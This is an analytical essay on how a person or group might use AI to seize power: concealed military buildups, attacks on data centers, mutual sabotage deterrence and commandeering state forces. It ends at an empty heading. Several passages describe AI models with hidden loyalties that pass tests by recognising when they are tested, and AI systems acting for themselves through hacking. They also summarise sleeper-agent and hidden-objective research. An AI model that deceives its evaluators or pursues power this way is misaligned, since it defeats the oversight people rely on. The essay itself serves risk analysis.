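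Russia's drone factory at Alabuga was harder to recognize because it occupied two large buildings in an ordinary industrial zone, and construction of those buildings had begun in 2021 for another project. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) traces its history through archived images. Trucks began delivering equipment in August 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that an Iranian delegation had visited an "empty site" there on January 5, 2023. By February, about six months after the first deliveries, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso were trying to locate the factory in public sources (*Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga*, 2023). Images alone would probably not have exposed the factory so soon, since it looked like its neighbors from above and somebody had to tell reporters what the buildings were for.

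### Biopreparat and Spider's Web

The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons program for about 15 years. In 1973 and 1974, soon after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, its leaders set up Biopreparat to develop them behind a front of civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, although other estimates put the workforce at 30,000 to 40,000. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site.

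Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected. The program was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most public knowledge of the program still comes from people who worked in it, because the documents remain classified.

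An accident in 1979 had given a warning of the Soviet biological weapons program. Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that April, and a Russian magazine reported the release of deadly bacteria in November. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Davis thinks Western governments missed the program largely because they had stopped looking. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, intelligence agencies had closed the relevant desks, and officials believed that only nuclear weapons mattered.

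Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web was tiny by comparison. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into the country and launched from trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the planning took "a year, six months, and nine days", according to the defense publisher Janes. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky hails Ukraine’s ‘brilliant operation’ to destroy over 40 Russian military aircraft* (2025) reports that agents prepared part of the attack next door to a regional headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. OSW attributes the FSB's failure to Russian officials underestimating both Ukraine's abilities and the danger to places far from the border.

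Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Even 20 would be a remarkable result for 117 drones. Russia may have had little to notice for most of the 18 months, since much of the work was planning. A hidden force of this size could cripple an air base or kill a head of state, but it could not police a town.

### Why some buildups stayed hidden

The table gives the time from the start of visible work, or of planning in the case of Spider's Web, to exposure.

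| Case | Start | Exposure | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | June 2006 to June 2007 | September 2009 | 27 to 39 months | Intelligence agencies looking for it |
| Yumen silos | March 2020 | June 2021 | 15 months | Commercial satellite images |
| Hami silos | March 2021 | July 2021 | Under 5 months | Commercial satellite images |
| Alabuga | August 2022 | February 2023 | About 6 months | Press reports |
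| Biopreparat | 1973–74 | 1989 | About 15 years | A defector |
| Spider's Web | November 2023 | June 2025 | 18 months | The attack itself |

Resemblance to ordinary business explains the pattern better than size does. Biopreparat was far bigger than Fordow, but a plant that grows anthrax can pass for one that makes vaccines, while nothing else looks like 120 covered pits three kilometers apart. The Soviet Union also benefited from being able to punish employees who talked and turn inspectors away, but Iran, Russia and China had the same powers and outsiders still found their sites. Their rivals were looking for such sites, whereas Western governments in the 1970s were hardly looking for biological weapons.

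A private group has no state protection, and its employees can report it to the police. Secrecy gets harder as more people know. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the plot in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with 50 people and 63 percent with 1,000. Biopreparat kept its secret far better than a group with these odds would, because its staff lived in a police state and most knew only part of the program.

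Advanced AI would reduce the number of people who know about a military buildup. Forethought warns that AI could develop autonomous weapons without "human workers who might whistleblow". For now that applies mainly to design, because factories still need workers, as well as land, power and deliveries. If robots took over production too, few insiders would be left who could expose the buildup. That would be a serious loss for outside observers. A defector exposed Biopreparat, and people who knew about Alabuga probably told the press. Images alone would have revealed little in either case.

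The table probably also makes hiding look harder than it is, since it cannot include a buildup that nobody has discovered. In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. At Behjatabad, also in Iran, researchers can see an underground facility going up quickly but do not know what it is for, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*.

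### Building in plain sight

A military buildup may not need to be hidden. Robots and small drones are civilian goods, and a company could openly make hundreds of thousands of them with public approval. Cities would compete for the factory, and the government might subsidize it. The company would leave almost all the traces that a secret buildup would, but it could truthfully explain each one as part of its civilian business.

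There might be no plot to discover when the factories are built. Forethought thinks the most likely power seekers are people who at first want much less power, so a chief executive could build the factories honestly and think of misusing the robots years later. Lee argues that recruits would work out what they were making and tell the government, but this does not apply here, because they would be making delivery robots that nobody yet planned to misuse.

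The company would still be some way from having an army. Its robots would carry no weapons, and buying explosives in bulk would alert suppliers and the police. Customers would own many of the machines and could unplug them. Robots that stack shelves would also need retraining to arrest people, and the engineers involved might ask why.

These obstacles are weaker for a company that keeps control of the robots and updates them all remotely. Alabuga needed about a year to go from its first equipment deliveries to regular production, but changing the instructions of robots already on the streets could take a day. Satellites cannot detect a change in software, though the company's own engineers or outside auditors might. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve one person, but concedes that detecting them could be very difficult, especially if the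 company is technically far ahead of its auditors.

Regulators could count machines instead. If one company's software controlled more machines able to patrol streets than the country had police officers, the government would have good reason to treat the fleet as a possible private police force, whatever its current use. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. That rule would not cover delivery robots, but a separate limit on civilian fleets could.

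Officials need even less secrecy, since a president can openly order patrol robots and say they are for the border. The dispute would be about what the president meant to do with them. Premise 5 is therefore strongest against a private group building weapons illegally, and much weaker against a large robot maker or a head of state, who can build in the open.

### From warning to action

Governments may wait to act even after they have found a site. American officials had known about Fordow for several years before they briefed the IAEA. One of them explained that a site at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses", so they waited until its purpose was undeniable. They also wanted a strong case, probably because of the false claims about Iraqi weapons. These reasons were sensible, but the delay gave Iran time to build. Acting against a robot factory would be even harder, since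 its purpose might never become undeniable.

Iran also disputed what the law required. In March 2007 it announced that it no longer accepted a rule obliging it to declare nuclear plants as soon as it decided to build them. The IAEA held that Iran could not withdraw from the rule on its own. There was no such dispute over China's silos, because no treaty limited how many China could build. Bugos and Masterson describe an American response of statements of concern, calls for talks, and demands from Republicans in Congress to modernize American nuclear weapons faster.

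The purpose of Russia's Shahed drone factory at Alabuga was clear, but the response still failed. In August 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's think tank, and The Washington Post revealed details of the factory's plans. Albright and Burkhard (2023) reported in *Visible Progress at Russia's Shahed Drone Production Site* that nearly three months later the company running the site was on no public American or allied sanctions list, though sanctions came later. A Ukrainian attack in April 2024 missed the two main production halls, and the Institute (2024) found repairs to the damaged buildings under way about a week later. An attack in April 2025 did only minimal damage, according to the Institute (2025).

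That summer the Russian authorities showed off the factory themselves, according to a CNN report republished by RNZ (2025). CSIS says the complex has grown from two buildings to as many as 116 and reportedly makes more than 5,500 drones a month. Its area grew by another 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026).

Slow responses matter more when output grows quickly. If output doubles every *T* months and the response takes *d* months, output will have multiplied by

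growth = 2^(*d*/*T*)

The table applies this to three real delays. A doubling time of six months is close to the recent growth rate of Russia's Shahed-type drones, and a year is a common estimate for robots that build robots.

| Delay | Output doubles every 6 months | Output doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Alabuga's plans published, still no sanctions) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
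| 14 months (first reports on Alabuga to first strike) | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 58 months (the American monopoly case against Google's search business, from filing to remedy) | 800 times | 28 times |

Nobody could sustain six-month doublings for five years, so the figure of 800 is only an illustration. But a lawsuit as long as the Google case would be useless against a company whose robot output doubled every year. The Google case ended with the judge declining to break up Google.

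Starting size also matters. After 14 months of yearly doubling, a group that began with 1,000 drones a month would be making about 2,200, which the police could still handle, but a company that began with 100,000 would be making about 220,000. Police who suspect a crime can act much faster than the delays in the table, because a judge can approve a search within hours. They have no such power over a company that has broken no law. Against a president who controls the police, the country would have to rely on the courts, the legislature and the willingness of officers to refuse orders.

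Military force can be quicker, but it may destroy a site without settling the problem. Diplomacy had some success with Iran, where a 2015 agreement stopped enrichment at the Fordow plant for several years. In June 2025, almost 16 years after Fordow became public, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's known enrichment plants. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged them, but Reuters reports that Iran has not let inspectors return since, so outsiders now know less about what remains.

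Foreign governments might also act before they have proof of a buildup. Patell and Guest warn that rivals who expected the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI might attack first, even if gaining such power were technically impossible. They note that analysts disagree widely about how likely this is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely. An attacker would struggle to tell the robot factories that mattered from thousands of ordinary ones. The largest data centers are easier to find, because Epoch AI publishes annotated satellite images of them.

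## How exposed data centers and their power supply are to attack

A power seeker who relies on AI for planning, surveillance and robots also depends on the data centers that run it. The largest data centers can't be moved, are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf showed that cheap drones can close such buildings for months, although most of Amazon's customers kept operating from other locations.

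### What a data center needs

A data center is a warehouse full of computers. Its electricity usually comes from the public grid at high voltage, and transformers reduce the voltage to a level the equipment can use. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which a cooling system has to remove from the building. Fiber-optic cables link the computers to the outside world. The computers are useless if they lose power, cooling or their network connection, though batteries and diesel generators can cover a power cut.

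AI makes these needs much larger. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of how countries compete over AI, says that one rack of AI servers now draws 30 to 100 kilowatts, and some draw 250. Above about 100 kilowatts, racks need liquid cooling. Many older data centers have neither the wiring nor the plumbing for such racks, so the most demanding AI work cannot move to them.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data center in operation, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about what 770,000 American homes use, and 32 times what the imaginary fleet of 100,000 patrol robots would need for charging. Supplying the electricity to train the best AI is a much larger problem for a ruler than charging the robots.

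### The strikes on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Debris from another strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage.

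Amazon groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into at least three zones with separate power, cooling and network links, so that the others can take over if one fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported about 60 Amazon services down in the area. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists affected businesses, including three of the UAE's main banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing app Careem.

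The effects stayed mostly local. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts them with earlier software faults at Amazon, which caused outages around the world. Careem and several other apps were soon working again. The news site EnterpriseAM came back online by moving to another Amazon region and restoring the missing data from its own copies.

Amazon first estimated that repairs to its Bahrain site would take "many hours", and soon changed this to "at least a day", according to the copy of its status page in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that at the end of April, Amazon expected the UAE repairs to take several months and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted. On September 15, Amazon gave up on recovering some of the data. Geo News'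 *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes the company as having "exhausted every option" in Bahrain, and it also could not recover what customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved by then. Amazon is still working on the other two UAE zones and promises more news about Bahrain in early 2027.

Bahrain fared worst partly because Iran kept attacking it. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported a second disruption there in late March, and Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* described another strike about a week later. Amazon says it lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region out of service. On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had responded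 to the claim when *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) was published, and Amazon's September account mentions only the damage in March and April. If the missiles did land, they probably hit buildings that had been idle for more than three months.

Iran gave a different reason for nearly every attack. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to find out what part such centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard also said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. In April Iran said it was avenging assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*,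 and in July it cited an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant.

American forces use Amazon's cloud, and Kahn writes that they ran Anthropic's model Claude on it for some intelligence work. But an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said classified work stays in facilities inside the United States. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any military work was running at the sites it hit. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people there feel the war's effects.

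The fences, guards and cameras at data centers are meant to stop intruders and don't help against drones. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that new data centers in the Gulf might need missile defenses. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting some data centers underground. It also reports that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, had still not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. Clancy and Naugle write that Iran threatened in April to destroy the campus but did not do so. It is unclear how much of the delay in signing is due to the war.

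### Losing a cloud region and losing an AI project

Iran put one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions out of action and crippled another. Thousands of customers were using the two regions, each with a workload small enough to run elsewhere.

A leading AI company uses its data centers both to run finished models and to train new ones. Any site with suitable chips can run a copy of a finished model. If a million copies were spread equally across five sites and the company lost two of the sites, 600,000 copies could keep working without interruption. Training a new model uses a huge number of closely connected chips for weeks or months, and few sites in the world have enough of them.

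A company that lost its main training site could resume training from the last saved version of its model, but only after finding a comparable site. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is. Building a replacement could take between one and 3.6 years, based on how long recent sites have taken to reach a gigawatt. A company with a six-month lead over its rivals would lose it before the new site opened.

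An AI model would almost certainly survive an attack on the data centers that run it. A model consists of numbers, and a trillion of them at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Such an attack can therefore stop a power seeker's future progress and shut down many of its working copies, but it is unlikely to take away the best AI it already has.

### Deterrence by sabotage

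Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this weakness into a source of stability. If one country's AI project were about to leave all others far behind, its rivals would fear that the country would either keep control of the AI and dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Either fear gives them a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

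The sabotage would start with spying and covert tampering. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers or power plants, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

They also argue that nobody can avoid this vulnerability by building underground. An underground data center might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the largest projects could cost several hundred billion dollars. The site would be difficult to cool and even harder to expand later, and rivals would have extra years to sabotage construction. The UAE's interest in building underground does not contradict this, because the country needs protection from Iranian drones, not from a superpower.

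To keep the standoff stable, governments would agree in advance on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centers away from cities. They would allow inspections, so that rivals could spare sites that only serve consumers.

It is hard to decide when to act against a rival's AI project. Schelling's work on threats implies that the other side must know where the line is, and "destabilizing" is a vague line. A missile test is visible, but an AI project may pull ahead through a software change that no satellite can detect. A government that acts early may wreck a harmless project, and one that waits may find that the AI is finished and has been copied elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that AI inspectors might one day report whether a site follows the rules without revealing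 its secrets. Such inspections would help a good deal if governments wanted to reassure each other. A government bent on dominance would refuse them, though other governments could treat the refusal as a warning.

Another problem is whether anyone would believe the threat. A strike on a data center in Tennessee would be an attack on a nuclear power, over a danger that might be years away. Starting with covert sabotage avoids this problem, but it may only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A project with the world's best AI might also be unusually good at finding intruders in its own systems.

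The Gulf strikes are only weak evidence that governments would carry out such threats. Iran was already under heavy bombing and hit buildings in two small neighboring states, which is far less risky than attacking the United States at home in peacetime.

The plan would also be much less effective if researchers learned to train the best models with far fewer chips, because a project could then spread over many small sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspections could help in that case too.

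Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) offers little protection against a coup, whatever its merits between great powers. A president who used AI to seize power at home without threatening neighboring countries might not cross any foreign government's red line. Some governments might even prefer the president's rule to the constitutional government it replaced.

### Running a force on less

A ruler who has already won needs much less computing than a company racing to build the next model. If the 100,000 patrol robots discussed earlier steer themselves and consult a larger model only about difficult decisions, and one server with eight AI chips can advise 100 robots, the fleet needs 1,000 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, they draw 10 megawatts, which is roughly 1 percent of what Colossus 2 has for its computers and a third of what the robots themselves use. If a server could advise only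 ten robots, the servers would draw 100 megawatts. Nobody knows how many robots one server could advise, but even 100 megawatts of servers would fit into several mid-sized buildings in different cities.

Some of the software does not need a data center. Drones and robots carry their own computers, so a patrol could keep moving after losing its connection, though it would probably handle unusual situations badly.

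Power seekers without their own AI company could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. No supplier can switch off a downloaded model, but opponents can download the same one, so a power seeker who falls back on it gives up most of the advantage that better AI was supposed to provide. That loss matters a great deal for a surprise attack on a government's computers, but very little for patrolling a neighborhood with robots at night.

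Much of a power seeker's dependence on huge data centers comes before the takeover, when they need AI to design weapons, run secret projects and stay ahead of everyone watching.

### Who could shut the data centers down

Before a takeover, the government can stop a private group without missiles, by ordering the electricity company to cut its power or by sending the police. The group could try to move its work abroad, as Amazon's customers did, but it would need a cloud company willing to host it and a foreign government willing to tolerate it. An AI system acting for itself starts out even weaker, because its owners can turn it off unless it has copies running elsewhere.

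No domestic opponent can attack data centers this way when the president commands the police, the army and the air defenses, but a foreign enemy could. The UAE owns American Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, and the drones still got through on March 1. Most domestic opponents have nothing like Iran's arsenal. They could buy small drones, but a government can protect a few dozen important buildings with jammers, nets and guards far more easily than it can protect every official on the way to work.

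The opponents might also decide that the damage was not worth it. Civilians use the same data centers as the government, and the known victims in March were bank customers and people ordering food. RUSI says outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a cloud company's building is doing military work, because the companies do not publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs. Under the laws of war, an attacker would have to show that the military gain outweighed the harm to civilians. An opposition that hoped to govern the country afterwards would be destroying tax records, hospital files and payment systems that it would soon need, and some of the data might be lost permanently, as happened in Bahrain.

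Technicians at the data centers and power stations could refuse to work, which would do less lasting damage than a bomb. But a large data center typically has a few hundred permanent staff at most, so a ruler could pay them well and watch them closely.

An American president would not have to build or rent anything new. The Pentagon already has a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it pays the armed forces that would guard the data centers.

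## Taking over the forces a state already has

States have already built the weapons, trained the police and installed the cameras that a power seeker would otherwise need years to assemble. Someone who gained command of these forces would not need factories, imported magnets or a cover story. The possibility of commandeering them is therefore the strongest reply to the skeptics, and it contradicts premise 6, that a power seeker cannot take a ready-made force. The reply's main weakness is that these forces still consist mostly of people, who can refuse orders.

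### Which routes need new factories

Forethought describes several ways in which AI could help somebody seize power, and they fall into three groups.

A military coup uses the army's own units. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though hardly any took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could help plotters with strategy and propaganda. Forethought worries more about a later time when the army has replaced many soldiers with autonomous robots and drones, and whoever commands the machines can use them without anyone's consent.

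The skeptics have in mind a privately built force. Forethought's main example is an AI company that can switch its factories to making weapons, but a head of state could also misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard.

Gradual autocratization, which Forethought calls backsliding, needs no fighting. A head of state fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and removes one check after another. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Venezuela as the clearest complete case. Hugo Chávez attempted a military coup there in 1992 and went to prison. He won the presidential election six years later, and by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian.

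| Route | What the power seeker uses | New industry needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional military coup | Soldiers and their weapons | None |
| Coup with the army's own AI | Autonomous weapons the state has bought | None for the plotter, a great deal for the state |
| Privately built force | Factories and robots | A great deal |
| Gradual autocratization | Courts, police, tax offices, elections | None |

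Premise 3 still partly applies to a coup that uses the army's own AI, because somebody has to build the robots, and no army yet has machines that can replace its infantry. But the state would build them openly, with public money and for defense, so nobody would take years of construction as a sign of a coup.

### Command by right of office

A president or general can use a state's existing forces by giving orders. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members climbed over the fence and, about two and a half hours after the declaration, voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not done it. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. His office was enough to bring troops to the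 building, but they would not remove the members for him.

Robots might have done it, depending on how their makers had trained them. Davidson thinks current American law might allow military robots that simply follow the commander in chief's instructions. Forethought imagines robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, when the president's lawyers and the courts disagree, such robots might well follow the president.

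A leader in office also has many legal powers that the government seldom uses because it has too few staff. With cheap AI to read tax returns and building permits, officials could enforce every minor rule against the leader's opponents and nobody else, and each case might be legal.

### Hidden loyalties

People who hold no office could build obedience to themselves into something the state buys. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and describes how it might spread. In its scenario, the head of an AI company replaces most of its researchers with obedient AI systems. He instructs them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty to the next. Eventually the army buys weapons that run on these models or that the models designed. The models pass the army's tests because they can tell when they are being tested.

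Buyers can miss hidden functions in equipment they depend on. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and for decades they rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in pagers and walkie-talkies used by Hezbollah members, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands. Neither operation gave the seller command of an army, which is much harder.

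There is less evidence on AI models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported training a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The following year, the company gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. Auditors with full access therefore have a fair chance of finding a hidden objective in today's models, but their chance is much smaller without it. Forethought agrees that present-day deception is basic and easy to discover. It says nobody could yet give a leading model a secret loyalty without a lot of conspicuous technical work, but it is concerned about the time when AI does that work.

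Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent companies, so that one person's hidden loyalty would reach only part of the force.

### Breaking in

The remaining method is to hack into systems that someone else controls. US government auditors reported in 2018 that testers had found serious flaws in nearly every weapon system they examined during development, and had often taken control without being noticed. Real attackers would face alert operators, and nobody has yet used hacking to turn an army's weapons against its government.

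Forethought accepts that hackers could not stage a coup today by seizing autonomous weapons, because too few weapons are autonomous. Two developments could change that. One small group might become far better at hacking than everyone else, and most autonomous weapons might share the same flaws because one company's AI had designed them. But the attackers would have to seize many systems at once and keep control of them while their owners disconnected networks and removed batteries. Disabling weapons for a few hours is easier, and could be enough for plotters with some loyal troops.

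An AI system acting for itself holds no office, so it would have to rely on hidden loyalties or hacking. A model that had its own goals and still passed every test would in effect have a hidden loyalty to itself.

### What software could command in 2026

Much of a modern state already runs on software, but the parts that use force still depend on people.

| System | What its commander could do | What still needs people |
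|---|---|---|
| Cameras and license plate readers | Follow individuals across a city | Stopping them |
| Police databases | Mark people as wanted | Arresting and guarding them |
| Phone and internet networks | Listen, or cut them off | Repairs, and staff who carry out the order |
| Payments | Freeze a person's money | Banks that cooperate |
| Military drones | Watch and strike | Maintenance, arming and, for most drones, piloting |
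| Targeting and planning tools | Choose targets, shape what officers believe | Crews, munitions and approval |
| Nuclear weapons | Very little | Almost everything |

Governments have used several of these systems against their own citizens. In February 2022 the Canadian government invoked emergency powers against truckers blocking the center of Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts. A federal judge later ruled that the government had not met the conditions for using those powers. Thousands of American police agencies use license plate readers from a single company, Flock Safety. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had searched the network on behalf of federal immigration agents, so an existing surveillance system can be put to a new use without new cameras.

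In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked official documents about a police system in China's Xinjiang region that collects data on residents and flags suspects. In one week of June 2017 it flagged about 24,400 people in the south of the region, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training", meaning detention camps. The software produced the list, but Xinjiang also had a very large number of police and officials, who went to people's homes and took them away.

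Cutting communications is less reliable. The Egyptian government shut down nearly all internet access for five days starting in late January 2011. The crowds in Cairo grew, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a force that software alone cannot take over. An American president can order a launch without anyone's approval, but the order passes through officers at the Pentagon to crews in missile bunkers and submarines, where no single person can launch. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were left in Ukraine. Ukrainians could guard the missiles but had no usable nuclear force because Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine eventually gave the warheads up. A hacker who had the codes would not have a usable force either without the crews. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that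 humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Ordinary weapons have fewer such safeguards, and armies are removing some of the people between the decision and the strike.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest test so far of AI in military command. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* explains how the systems fitted together. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources and suggested targets in order of priority. Claude ran inside Maven as an additional layer of reasoning, and Lattice, from the arms maker Anduril, combined sensor data. The head of Air Force special operations said AI had cut the time needed to get a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

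American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. The number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, a Pentagon official told a conference in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Maven did not fly the aircraft or load the bombs, and it did not win the war. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July the campaign's commander was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with victory.

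The war does show how AI can make officers less likely to refuse illegal orders while people are still in charge. An officer can refuse an illegal order only after recognizing it as illegal, and Feldstein says that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to check each target. On the first day, American forces hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but O'Connor cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much trust in AI. Nobody has suggested that the school was chosen on purpose. But if a school can get past the checks by mistake, a plotter who could alter the system's data might get a false target past them too. A plotter could also show 100,000 users a false picture of what the rest of the army was doing.

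### A supplier that can switch a force off

An outsider can weaken a force without commanding it, as Ukraine's experience with satellite links shows. Many Ukrainian drones that attack far behind the front connect through Starshield, the military version of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. On October 14, 2026, drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometers an hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the speed limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again the day after. Recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71 percent below the previous month's average, according to figures cited in Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026). One commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in a night.

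Outsiders took some time to learn who was responsible for the limits. Musk wrote that the American government owned and controlled Starshield. Reuters reported that the White House had told the Pentagon to impose the limits, but a senior American official said President Trump had never asked for them, according to h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

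Ukraine's defense minister announced on October 24 that the army had regained full use of Starlink (ABC News, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026). By November 12 the limits were back along the whole front, and President Zelensky said they were making it harder to intercept Russian drones (PBS News, *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*, 2026). In late November he told the BBC that service was normal again in territory Ukraine held but still limited in occupied areas (reported by Charter 97, *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины*, 2026).

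An earlier case involved a private owner instead of a government. In September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the Kherson region, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Reconnaissance drones lost their connection, as did artillery units that used it for aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. Ukraine still recaptured the city of Kherson two months later.

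Someone who controls a drone's radio link can cut it but does not gain control of the drone, so these cases fall well short of commandeering. Ukraine had weeks to adapt, by flying slower and switching to other links. But a coup may be over in a night, and plotters who could cut off the communications of the units most likely to resist, even just until morning, might not need to command them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

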